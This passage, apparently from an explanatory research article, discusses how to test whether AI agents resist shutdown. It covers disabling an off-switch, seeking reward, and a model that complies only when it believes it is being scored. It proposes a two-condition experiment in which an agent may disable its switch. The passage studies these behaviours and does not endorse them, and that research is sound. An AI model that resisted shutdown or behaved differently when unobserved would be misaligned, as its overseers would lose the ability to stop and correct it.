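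Højmark and colleagues' method could help to show whether a model resists shutdown because it is seeking reward. Researchers could train one copy of the model to believe that the grader rewards finished problems and another to believe that it rewards accepting shutdown. If the second copy stopped resisting, that would suggest that it was seeking reward. This matters in practice because a model that accepts shutdown only for reward may do so in every test and behave differently when it believes that nobody is scoring it.

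### The comparison nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to train a fixed-reward agent and a choice-informed agent in the same environment and give both a switch they can disable. In the nearest work, Cullen and colleagues changed only the reward function, but their alternative rewarded neutrality about when the agent shuts down, and Hudson changed the goal in the prompt. Neither compared an agent that treats a press of the switch as evidence about what the human wants with one that does not.

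Language models don't settle the question indirectly, because they don't fit neatly into either class. Suppose a model stops as soon as it verifies the operator's signature. It might be inferring that the operator has a good reason to stop it, following a rule, or pursuing a goal that includes compliance. All three would produce the same score in *ShutdownMod*.

The most promising candidate for a direct test of shutdown behaviour is the Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained in *AssistanceZero*. It helps a person build a structure without being told which one. The method extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for learning board games, with a neural network that predicts both the person's actions and the rewards, so the assistant can plan under uncertainty about the person's goal. In a study with human participants, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their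 buildings, which is evidence that a choice-informed agent can be useful in a fairly complex task. But nobody seems to have run a shutdown test on this assistant or any other agent trained in an assistance game.

The standard example suggests one such test, with two conditions. In one, a simulated owner presses the switch exactly when clearing the room would be bad, which is 20% of the time. In the other, a simulated child presses it at random, also 20% of the time. A choice-informed agent should leave the switch alone with the owner and disable it with the child. An agent whose reward is a fixed 4 for every room should disable it in both conditions. Both agents would need the same learning rule, and that rule would need to account for interruptions, because a Q-learning agent might leave the switch alone in both conditions for reasons unrelated to what the owner wants.
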